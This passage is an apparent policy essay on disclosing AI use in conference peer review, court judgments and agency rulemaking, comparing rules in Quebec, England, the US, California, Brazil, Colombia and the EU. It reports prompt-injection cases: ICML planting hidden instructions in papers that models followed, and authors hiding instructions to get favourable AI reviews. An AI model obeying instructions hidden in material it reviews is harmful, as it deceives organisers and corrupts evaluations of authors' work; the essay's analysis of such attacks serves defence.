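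*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers hid instructions in each paper telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer would almost never write both by chance, and in tests most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. The organisers found 795 reviews this way, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and deleted them after checking each by hand. Of those people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, which also affected their co-authors.

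The trap missed anyone who noticed the instruction or rewrote the model's text. In Kim's survey, which excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, so authors who insisted on a review without AI could not be sure of getting one. Many of the 165 blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. Under the looser rule, 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that it explicitly prohibited, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. One survey respondent said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

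ICLR 2026 allowed AI but required reviewers to disclose any use of it. It warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected, and told authors to send area chairs evidence of such errors confidentially. ICLR ran two detectors over all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a poor review. Reviewers with repeated flags for poor work will lose their place in the reviewer pool, but ICLR's account of the year doesn't give their number or mention rejecting any reviewer's paper over a bad review.

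ICML penalized any banned AI use it could prove and said it wasn't judging the quality of the reviews. That is close to the process view of reasons, on which it matters who did the thinking. ICLR instead based penalties on whether the review was any good, which is nearer the text view. ICLR's approach is fairer to a careful reviewer who used AI to fix their English, but it lets through a plausible report that nobody thought about.

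### Why organisers are tempted anyway

By early November 2026, ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers under review and 125,048 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the reviews took 188 working years, at three hours each. In their simulation, the conference rejected one in four of the papers that belonged in the top tenth. Returning to 2026's number of reviews per paper would take roughly 50 more working years and slightly improve selection. By contrast, the 23,652 AI reviews generated for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost about $1,380, or roughly six cents each.

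AI reviewers also catch flaws that people miss. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews spotted an error that researchers had planted in a paper, whereas GPT-4, now an old model, could find some such flaws. Wu describes trials at STOC and ICML in 2026 that gave authors AI feedback on their drafts. More than a third of authors with theory papers found gaps that took over an hour to fix.

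Consistency is a weaker argument for AI reviews. A model does tend to give similar scores when asked twice about the same paper. But in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three of the six AI reviewers rated at least 96 percent of 150 papers a weak accept or better, which is little help to a conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions. The six also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between their rankings from 0.15 to 0.66, so an author's chances could depend on which product a reviewer uses.

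Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Reviewers promise not to share a manuscript, and pasting it into a commercial chatbot sends it to a company. ICML's looser rule therefore required tools that don't train on what users enter and limit how long they keep it. Among the tools for which reviewers in Kim's survey specified their type of access, only 16 percent were enterprise or university versions. A standard subscription could still comply if the reviewer had opted out of training, but the organisers had no way to check.

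AI reviewers are also easy to manipulate. Some authors hide instructions in their papers that tell a model to write a favourable review, a technique ICML also used on its reviewers. Conferences reject papers when they find this. Baumann and colleagues tested a method that breaks no rule. They had a model rewrite each paper using an AI review of it, then sent the new version back to the AI reviewers without a human checking it. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the science was meant to stay the same. A good editor could also raise a paper's score with human reviewers, but could not do it within minutes for every author who asked.

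Secrecy makes manipulation worse. A conference that knows an AI wrote a review can search the paper for hidden text and treat the score with suspicion, but an area chair who believes a human wrote the review has no reason to check.

### Reviews that carry a label

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a general AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system checked each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no score or recommendation. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered with free credits.

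In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more and made more technical errors of their own. About half of the committee members who responded said the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

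Labelling AI reviews removes much of the objection to hidden ones. Authors know they are answering an AI, and area chairs can decide how much weight to give its opinion. Labelling also makes copying easier to expose. If a human reviewer borrows heavily from the official AI review, the authors can compare the two, as the customers in *Crinion* compared the judge's ruling with their opponent's submissions.

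The label doesn't remove the AI's influence on the people who decide. Only 13.8 percent of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 percent said it hadn't. But if 13.8 percent held for two human reviewers per paper, more than 6,000 evaluations would have changed, and the writing experiments suggest that people underestimate such effects. Some of those changes were surely for the better, since reviewers should reconsider when they learn of a real error. But AAAI filtered papers in two phases and let authors reply only in the second, so a paper could fail in the first partly because of an AI criticism that its authors had no chance to rebut.

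Labeling the official AI review doesn't disclose AI use in the other reviews. A reviewer at AAAI could still have pasted a private chatbot's report into the review form without the authors knowing.

The order in which people see the reports may matter as much as whether AI reports are labelled. In a 2026 experiment, EMNLP, a conference on language processing, showed AI reviews only to authors, and only after the reply period had ended, so the AI reviews couldn't sway reviewers' first scores. A conference could also show reviewers the labelled AI report after they have submitted their own, then let them revise in public view. Any change of score would have a visible cause, and the authors could respond to it.

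## What disclosure rules require of courts and agencies

ICLR 2026 required its referees to disclose any use of AI in a review. Most courts require less of their judges. Some limit how judges may use AI but don't require them to disclose it, while others leave disclosure to the judge. Brazil requires an internal record of AI use, and Colombia requires a statement in the ruling itself.

Disclosure rules matter most when an AI-written draft contains no mistakes, because nothing else will reveal that a model wrote it. Suppose a judge hearing an eviction case asks a model to draft a ruling in the landlord's favour, checks every citation, rewrites about a fifth of the sentences and signs. The law is right and the facts match the record, so the tenant will learn that a model wrote most of the reasons only if a rule requires the judge to disclose it.

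### Limits on use with no duty to tell anyone

Quebec's limits are the strictest. The chief judges of its four levels of court signed common guidelines on August 31, 2026, which appear in French in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. A few months earlier, La Presse had reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that didn't exist. The province's Superior Court had also set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because AI had helped write the reasons, according to Blake's *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026).

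Under the guidelines, judges should not use AI for legal reasoning, for assessing evidence or credibility, or for writing any part of their analysis. AI "must not be used" if its effect or purpose is "formulating the reasons for a decision", as translated in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Despite the firm wording, these are recommendations. The courts' press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), also describes them as recommendations, but the chief judges insist in it that AI can't do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part).

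Judges may have AI correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, such as a speech, but this permission excludes draft judgments. The news report omits this important exception.

AI may also write a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, which the judge can check and then use as the basis for the part of a ruling that recounts the facts. The courts distinguish between reporting who said what, which a tool may help with, and deciding what is relevant, which only the judge may do. That line will be hard to keep, because any summary shorter than the transcript leaves something out. Merlin's account of kerbside voting in Texas was purely descriptive, but it omitted the 45-minute wait. For now the permission covers little, because the courts have no approved AI tool, tell judges not to give other tools confidential material, and concede that very little of what a judge deliberates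 over is not confidential.

An optional checklist at the end deals with anchoring more directly than most court rules do. Its questions include whether judges formed their own analysis before they consulted the tool and whether they kept some record of it. Another is whether disclosing the planned use would harm public confidence, though the courts never ask judges to make that disclosure.

The judiciary of England and Wales allows more uses of AI and is equally lenient about disclosure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task, provided judges always read the underlying documents themselves. It advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Unlike Quebec's objection that judging belongs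 to people, this one depends on the quality of the software, and it has weakened since October 2025.

Under the English guidance, judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. The tenant therefore has no right to ask about the draft, but the guidance encourages judges to ask litigants without lawyers whether they used a chatbot and how they checked its output.

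In October 2026 the English judiciary issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which complements the 2025 guidance and leaves the sentence about preparatory work in place. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement limits judges to approved tools and prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, a prohibition that brings the English position closer to Quebec's. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its requirement that every AI output "must be reviewed, verified and approved by the responsible judicial office holder".

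### A tax judge who disclosed anyway

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a procedural dispute about disclosure of documents, the English judge Christopher McNall disclosed his use of AI although he was not required to. McNall, who sits in the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber, explained at the end of his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary supplies to its members, in producing it. He had used it mainly to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as first drafts and checked them, and had not used it for legal research.

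McNall acknowledged that judges don't generally have to describe their preparation, but he thought it appropriate to do so in this case. He said the case suited AI because the parties had argued entirely in writing, there was no hearing, and he didn't have to decide whether any witness was honest.

The judge's disclosure took a few paragraphs and told the losing side which tool he had used, at what stage and for what. They could check whether the decision dealt with the point they cared about most in their written submissions. They couldn't see the summaries, so they had to take his word that these were accurate. It was also easy for him to be candid, because summarising is the use that judges find least embarrassing. A judge who had asked for a complete ruling in the landlord's favour would need more courage to disclose that.

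### Disclosure left to the judge's discretion

American federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 31, 2025, which is available to judges and staff but not to the public. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that a spokesperson declined to release a copy. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a letter to Senator Grassley by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users verify all AI output. It also recommends that they consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", to whom, and whether disclosure would fit with their other obligations, such as confidentiality.

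A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has fully followed this advice. The guidance also suggests no factors that favour disclosure, at least in the letter's summary. It went out the day before Judge Wingate refused to put his withdrawn Mississippi order back on the docket.

In September 2026, the task force that wrote the guidance had 30 recommendations ready and expected to present more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Judge Rodriguez told Law360 for *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. A company sued in Texas and in Ohio could therefore face different rules in each state, and it might not be able to find the rules for either.

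California published its rules and narrowed them before they became binding. In February 2025, the Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes policy for the state's courts, issued a model policy that required courts to label written or visual work for the public if "a substantial portion" of it was AI-generated. The binding version followed that July in the council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). Rule 10.430 requires a label only if the final version of a work "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The label must name the system and describe how the court used it.

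The change has some merit, because nobody can say exactly when a portion becomes substantial, and staff would have had to guess each time. But "entirely" is so narrow that a single human-written sentence removes the duty to label. An AI draft with a fifth of its sentences rewritten needs no label under the final rule, though it would surely have needed one under the February wording.

Rule 10.430 applies to court staff for any purpose, but to judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, such as writing a newsletter. Under a separate standard, judges deciding cases "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content they provide to the public. A law clerk who drafts an opinion with AI falls under the rule as court staff, while the judge who signs it falls under the standard. The two texts don't settle which one governs the opinion, but this will hardly matter in practice, since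 few judges sign a draft unchanged.

Individual California courts may adopt stricter policies or ban generative AI altogether. Any court that didn't ban it had to have a policy by December 15, 2025.

### A record kept inside the court

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, allows judges to use language models for support, provided they review the output and don't let it decide cases (Resolution 615, March 2025). If a judge uses generative AI to help write a ruling, Article 19 lets the judge decide whether to mention this in the text ("a critério do magistrado"), but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit.

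Of these rules, this one works best when judges are reluctant to talk about AI, because the record doesn't depend on their candour. It also gives administrators data that American courts lack, such as how many of a court's rulings began with an AI model and whether higher courts overturn those rulings more often.

The record does little to help the tenant. Article 19 gives the parties no right to see it, and a note that a judge used AI on a given day wouldn't show whether the judge had used it to shorten the text or to decide who should win. An automatic record also covers only tools that the court's system can monitor. The resolution lets judges subscribe to a commercial service themselves in some circumstances, and a court probably could not log that use without the judge's help.

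The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, also emphasises traceability in its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in courts.

### A statement in the judgment

Colombia requires the most. In January 2023 an appeals judge in Cartagena was deciding whether a health insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT several questions about the case and printed the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of due process, since the judge had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT, and it had not replaced him. The Court could examine this partly because he had been open about using it.

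The Court then set out principles for other judges. The first, transparency, requires judges to make clear that they used AI, to what extent, and where its results appear in their work, so that the people concerned can contest those results. The Court also told the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines. Those guidelines, issued in December 2024, include transparency among their principles.

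This rule is useful because it requires judges to say where the results appear. A general notice that "this court uses AI tools" would not help the tenant, since it would also be true if the judge had used AI only to correct punctuation. Under the Colombian principle, a judge who had a model write the analysis must say so. The tenant could then argue on appeal that the judge had not decided the case independently. As in *Evans*, the tenant would still have to rely on the judge's own account of the prompt, unless the judge printed it.

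The judges with the most to hide have the most reason to ignore the disclosure rule, and nothing in a well-checked opinion would expose them. But the rule makes a difference if their use of AI comes out another way, such as through a clerk or a chatbot's sentence left in the opinion. In Canada the tenant would then have to persuade a court that the judge hadn't thought about the case, while in Colombia the judge's failure to disclose would already be a breach.

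### Text that European regulators publish

At first glance, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act settles the matter for regulators. It requires anyone who uses AI in a professional capacity, including public authorities, to disclose that text has been generated or altered with AI if it is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

The duty does not apply, however, if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Lawmakers plainly had newspapers in mind, where a label seems unnecessary because an editor reads the copy and answers for it. A regulator meets both conditions almost by definition, because an official reads the document and the agency publishes it under its own name. If the boiler agency were European, its afternoon of light editing would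 probably exempt it from labelling the text.

Courts could interpret the exemption more strictly. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a judge could hold that skimming isn't review. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *SCHUFA*, where it looked past a formal human step to what the decision really depended on. Even under that reading, only officials who reviewed carelessly would have to disclose. The exemption is based on the assumption that a human check makes disclosure unnecessary, which the experiments on editing give reason to doubt.

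It is also unclear whether Article 50(4) covers the documents that matter most, regulations and judgments. A consultation paper exists to inform the public, but an agency publishes a regulation to bind people and a court publishes a judgment to settle a dispute. Someone could argue that informing the public is only a side effect of both.

Article 50(4) has applied since August 2, 2026. It is separate from the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027. Those duties could extend to some systems used in courts, as the Council of Europe notes in its annual report on AI in European justice systems. They may also be more useful to the losing party than Article 50(4). The high-risk list includes systems intended to help judges interpret facts and law, and systems for examining visa applications. Under Article 26(11), an authority that uses such a system to help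 make a decision about someone will have to tell that person it is doing so.

So from the end of 2027 an immigration office in the EU would probably have to tell the student that an AI system had helped process her application, even if an officer signed the refusal. The notice needn't identify which sentences the system wrote. The list classifies systems by their intended use, so an officer's use of an ordinary chatbot to read the file may fall outside it, at least until regulators or courts decide how to treat that.

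### What American agencies must publish

US agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. A 2020 executive order created the requirement, and Congress put it into law in 2022. An entry describes a tool and its purpose but doesn't identify the regulations that staff wrote with it.

Disclosure can also come too late for a legal challenge. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a challenger generally has 60 days to sue after a rule is published. If an agency first used a drafting tool in March and published the rule in June, the tool might not appear on a list until after the deadline.

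No federal statute or government-wide instruction appears to require a notice of AI use in the regulation itself. Section 553's list of what a proposed rule must contain doesn't include how the agency drafted it. In a short notice, the boiler agency could have named the model it used to sort 8,000 comments and draft replies, and said that two employees had reviewed the result. The tenants' lawyer would then have known to check the replies against the comments, starting with the heating engineers' letter.

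### Which rules would have exposed the draft

The table applies each rule to a text that a model wrote and a person then checked, partly rewrote and signed.

| Rule | What it demands | What the losing side would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Keep AI out of the reasons | Nothing, though the judge would have gone against the guidelines |
| England and Wales guidance | Read the documents and verify the output | Nothing, unless the judge volunteers it |
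| US federal interim guidance | Consider whether to disclose | Nothing, unless the judge chooses to disclose |
| California rule and standard | Label work that is entirely AI output; judges deciding cases consider disclosure | Nothing, unless the judge chooses to disclose |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Record the use inside the court | Nothing from the ruling; the court's administrators could find out |
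| Colombia, T-323 | State the use, its extent and its location | That a model wrote the reasons, if the judge complies |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Label AI text on matters of public interest | Probably nothing, because an official reviewed it and the agency takes responsibility |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Inform people when a listed system assists a decision about them | That AI was involved, if the system is on the list |
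| US agency inventories | List AI uses once a year | Perhaps that the agency has such a tool |

Even a Colombian judge can disclose only what staff have told them. Judge Neals didn't know his intern had used ChatGPT, so under a Colombian rule he would honestly have stated that he had used no AI. Quebec's guidelines address judges and don't mention their clerks. The English judiciary does tell judges to discuss AI with staff who use it. The DC Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* (2025) lets supervisors require their teams to report AI use internally but doesn't oblige them to.

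## What disclosure achieves, and what can be used instead of it

In Colombia, the tenant in the eviction case would at least learn that a model had written the reasons against her, if the judge included the notice. That knowledge helps only if she, a higher court or the judge can act on it.

### Arguments for a notice

Disclosure would show the tenant where to look for problems in the ruling. If the judge says that a model summarised the file, her lawyer can compare the ruling with what she submitted and search for points the summary dropped. If the judge says that a model drafted the analysis, the lawyer can ask what the judge told it to argue. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which suggests that judges could consult models about how ordinary people see things, proposes that litigants have a right to know which model the judge used and how the judge prompted it. *Challenges for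 Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) goes further, arguing that because small changes in a prompt can produce very different answers, the whole process behind an output must be open to challenge if a court relies on it.

A notice also gives a higher court a reason to ask questions. Under the Canadian test in *Cojocaru*, the court considers what a reasonable person who knew all the relevant facts would conclude, and a judge who discloses the draft has supplied one of those facts.

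Having to describe what the AI did may also make judges more careful. A judge who must write that a model drafted paragraphs 12 to 40 will probably reread them first, though nobody seems to have tested this on judges.

### Arguments against a notice

Judges don't say which paragraphs their clerks wrote, but that is a weak argument against singling out software, because a clerk can explain a draft afterwards and a model can't do so reliably.

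Privacy is a better objection to disclosure. A careful judge might ask a model for the best case for the landlord and then for the tenant, and the losing side could quote either request alone as proof of bias. The judge could avoid this by keeping the prompts private while still disclosing that a model wrote the draft.

Notices can also turn into boilerplate, unless the rule makes judges say, as Colombia's does, where the AI's results appear.

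Labels may also invite appeals against sound rulings, so a landlord who deserved to win could wait months longer for the flat. Experiments give this fear little support. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer and were readier to accept it when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. But people who lose real cases may have lawyers, who can argue that the judge relied on AI whatever their clients feel.

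Nondisclosure can also hurt the party that won, because a higher court that can't tell how the judge used AI may annul the ruling, as the appeals chamber in Esquel did.

### How much trust a judge loses by telling

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how admitting to AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output, didn't help. Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use.

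In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to suspicions that someone who discloses AI use is departing from the normal way of working, less committed to the job and less authentic. They warn that this distrust can encourage people to hide their AI use and can penalize those who comply with disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

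Studies of courts have found smaller losses. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) had 1,800 Americans read about a judge who set bail or a sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. The average legitimacy ratings on a five-point scale were 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14, respectively. Using AI alongside expertise therefore lowered the judge's rating by 0.08 points, or about 2.4 percent.

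This probably understates the reaction, because much of the scale measured opinions of judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial, and a story about one judge can't change those much. The words participants chose to describe what they had read shifted more. The score for positive over negative words fell from 7.2 for expertise alone to 5.6 for expertise with AI and 1.4 for AI alone.

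*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 7,651 participants in all. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewer had the final say, even if the reviewer barely looked at the algorithm's recommendation. Among Black liberals, human review closed only part of the gap. The 264 participants in the *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) experiment also rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone. Most of these studies concern recommendations, not drafts. A nationally representative survey excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* comes closer to drafting. Kenyans saw a chatbot law clerk's influence on rulings as no less legitimate than a human clerk's.

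If these results hold for real courts, a judge can admit to AI help without losing much public confidence by adding that a human reviewed it. But the public gives nearly the same credit for a minute's review as for a day's. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for nominal oversight that can make a flawed process look legitimate. A notice that merely mentions human review could therefore reassure the public without protecting the tenant. To be useful to her lawyer, the notice would have to specify what the judge read and checked.

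### When silence pays

Let T be the trust a judge loses by telling, E the trust the judge loses if somebody else reveals the AI use, and p the chance that somebody does. Telling costs T for certain, and silence costs pE on average. Silence therefore stops paying when

p > T / E

The middle of Schilke and Reimann's three figures for T is 18 percent. They found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, so this example assumes that E is 30 percent. Someone who cared only about trust would then stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 18/30, or 60 percent. If T is instead Fine's figure of 2.4 percent for judges and E stays the same, the threshold falls to 8 percent.

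Whether a judge reaches 8 percent depends mostly on how many mistakes are left in the rulings. Suppose a judge signs 100 AI-drafted rulings a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the judge away. The chance of exposure within the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, so telling is slightly better. If the judge then starts using software to check citations and cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 per ruling, the yearly chance drops to 1 percent. Silence then costs 0.3 points of trust on average, while telling still costs 2.4. (This assumes that the public marks the judge down once for disclosing, not again with every notice.)

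The judge in this example is now less likely to be exposed, but thinks no harder about the cases. An honest colleague whose rulings are equally clean loses eight times as much trust. A rule that relies on candour therefore works worst for AI drafts that can be identified only if the judge discloses them.

A court can change this by raising the chance of exposure, punishing concealment or making disclosure less embarrassing. In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann suggest that people may comply with a mandatory rule if the threat of exposure is real, for example because the organisation uses AI detectors. But detectors are poor evidence against an individual, especially one who has rewritten a fifth of the sentences. Schilke and Reimann also suggest making AI use normal and accepted at work, though they don't know whether the loss of trust will fade with time.

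### Whether a notice helps the person who decides

The evidence suggests that having to label a draft as AI-written wouldn't make a judge read it more sceptically. Authors in Hazra's experiment edited no more when they knew that an abstract came from AI, and Röttger's pop-up warnings didn't increase editing either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it had an AI label, but relied on it just as much.

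The most direct test of disclosure is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which tested the idea of Jakesch's experiment on 2,582 people. Participants' views moved toward those of a biased writing assistant, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. The same suggestions had a weaker effect when shown as plain text, so part of the influence came from writing with the assistant, which a notice does not change.

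Other methods can reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and reports smaller effects, or none, in studies that used techniques meant to counter anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, also found that such techniques helped. Paying people for accuracy and putting a page break between the anchor and the question did little, and giving them more to keep in mind made anchoring worse. These results concern numerical estimates, not drafts, but they suggest a judge needs a different way of working more than a warning or a short pause.

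### Deciding before reading the draft

The simplest change is for the judge to read what the parties wrote and note who should win, why, and which point is hardest before opening the model's draft. Quebec's optional checklist for judges already includes a question about whether they formed their own analysis first.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how reading order affected the opinions of 278 online shoppers. Participants read a product's description, then customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews in either order, and rated the product at each step. Whichever source came first anchored their opinion. The reviews could change an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews. People rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Choosing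 a dog leash for a friend is very different from deciding an eviction, but the result supports reading the submissions before the summary.

Writing down a view first doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists recorded their own estimate from a sample, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, whether that made their own better or worse, and time pressure increased this effect. Moving halfway is often sensible with numbers, because averaging two estimates can cancel some of their errors. A judge who must choose between the landlord and the tenant can't average the two. But if the judge changed sides after reading the draft, the note would show it, and a reviewing court could ask whether the draft had supplied a good reason, such as an overlooked precedent.

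Deciding first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of varying reliability and asked them to decide a civic question and defend the decision in an essay. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered the documents better, but with ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did better. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so a judge probably couldn't tell from experience which method was working.

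### Tools that comment on the judge's own text

Software can also respond to a draft the judge has written instead of supplying one. Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in *AnchoredAI*, built such a tool for Microsoft Word. It attaches short comments to particular passages, which they hoped would make people rely on AI less. They call this anchoring, a use of the word unrelated to the psychological bias.

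Twenty-two people revised short essays with this tool and with an ordinary chatbot, spending up to eight minutes on each. When the task was to fix grammar and style, chatbot users pasted about 199 words at a time and changed 22.5 percent of the essay. With the tool's comments, they pasted 35 words at a time and changed 6.8 percent. One participant said of the chatbot, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay". When the task was to improve the argument's structure, they still pasted less text at a time with the comments, but changed about the same share of the essay as with the chatbot.

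Participants felt more in control with the comments, but this is weak evidence of independence, since Jakesch's participants seldom noticed that a model had influenced them. The larger benefit for a court is that the judge has to write a text before the tool can comment on it. Participants also found the comments more mentally demanding than the chatbot, rating them 81 and 52 out of 100, and a judge who turned to AI to save work may well go back to the chatbot. Lou and colleagues see the extra effort as useful because it makes writers consider each change.

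### Keeping the drafts

Unlike either of those methods, a drafting record lets people outside the judge's chambers check what happened. California has created a simple version for police reports. Some police forces use software that drafts a report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer then corrects and signs the draft. The digital-rights group EFF complained that this software was built to hide which parts the AI had written.

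The law, SB 524, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces its text. An AI-assisted report must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from.

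The required disclosure sentence is the same whether the software wrote one line of the report or all of it, but anyone who can compare the saved AI draft with the final report can see what the officer added, removed or left alone. If the AI draft says that a suspect "reached for his waistband" and the footage doesn't show it, a defence lawyer can see that the phrase came from the software and ask why the officer signed it.

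In the eviction case, the rule would require the court to keep the model's first draft. An appeals court could then see that the judge had rewritten a fifth of the sentences and check whether any of the changes affected the reasoning. Storing drafts costs almost nothing. To protect private deliberation, the court could seal the file and let only the reviewing judges open it. American agencies would have to waive or narrow the privilege that now covers such material.

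The California law has gaps that a court should not copy. It doesn't require police to keep the instructions an officer gave the software, or any draft after the first. It covers systems that write from camera recordings or dictation, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it. It doesn't specify when a defendant may see the draft, although EFF expects judges, defence lawyers and auditors to use the draft. A judge who discusses a case with a chatbot on a private phone would escape a similar rule for courts, just as an official who used Signal might escape an agency's rule.

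No published study yet seems to show whether the law has made police reports more accurate. A judgment is also harder to check, because a report can be compared with the footage, but no recording can show that a judge should have believed the tenant.

### Showing reviewers the prompts

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher proposes that the policymakers and lawyers who review an AI's output inside an agency should see the prompts that produced it, so they can tell when a user has led the model to an answer. For example, a supervisor may find nothing wrong with ten persuasive pages against boiler inspections, but would read them differently after seeing that the prompt told the model to reject every criticism.

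Giving a supervisor the prompts along with the draft takes little effort and exposes nothing outside the agency. Nobody appears to have tested it, but it addresses a known problem, since a slanted prompt like the one Rodriguez used can produce a draft that shows no sign of the slant. The supervisor needs the whole conversation, not just the last request, because, as Ascher notes, over a long exchange a model may come to treat a user's assumption as established fact. The final prompt can then look neutral even though the slant entered twenty messages earlier. But a long conversation can take longer to read than the draft, and supervisors may soon stop reading them.

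The reviewer may also share the aim. If the head of the agency wanted the boiler rule gone and the staff knew it, everyone who saw the prompt would approve of it. Only someone outside that chain of command would object, so a reviewing court or an independent auditor needs to see the prompt too.

### Random audits

An auditor could pick rulings at random and compare each one's drafting record with what the judge disclosed and what the parties submitted. Audits raise the chance of exposing undisclosed AI use by careful judges, whose rulings contain no errors for a litigant to find.

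Auditors wouldn't need to check many rulings. If they audited one ruling in 1,000, the judge who signs 100 AI-drafted rulings a year would have about a 9.5 percent chance of exposure each year, just above the 8 percent threshold. Auditing one in 100 would raise the chance to 63 percent, which also exceeds the threshold based on Schilke and Reimann's larger figure. At that rate, a court that issues 10,000 rulings a year would need 100 working days for audits if each took a day. The estimate assumes that the record is complete and that the court publishes the auditors' findings, because a private reprimand doesn't reduce public trust in a judge. To protect judges' independence, auditors should check how a judge used AI and leave the outcome of the case to the appeals court.

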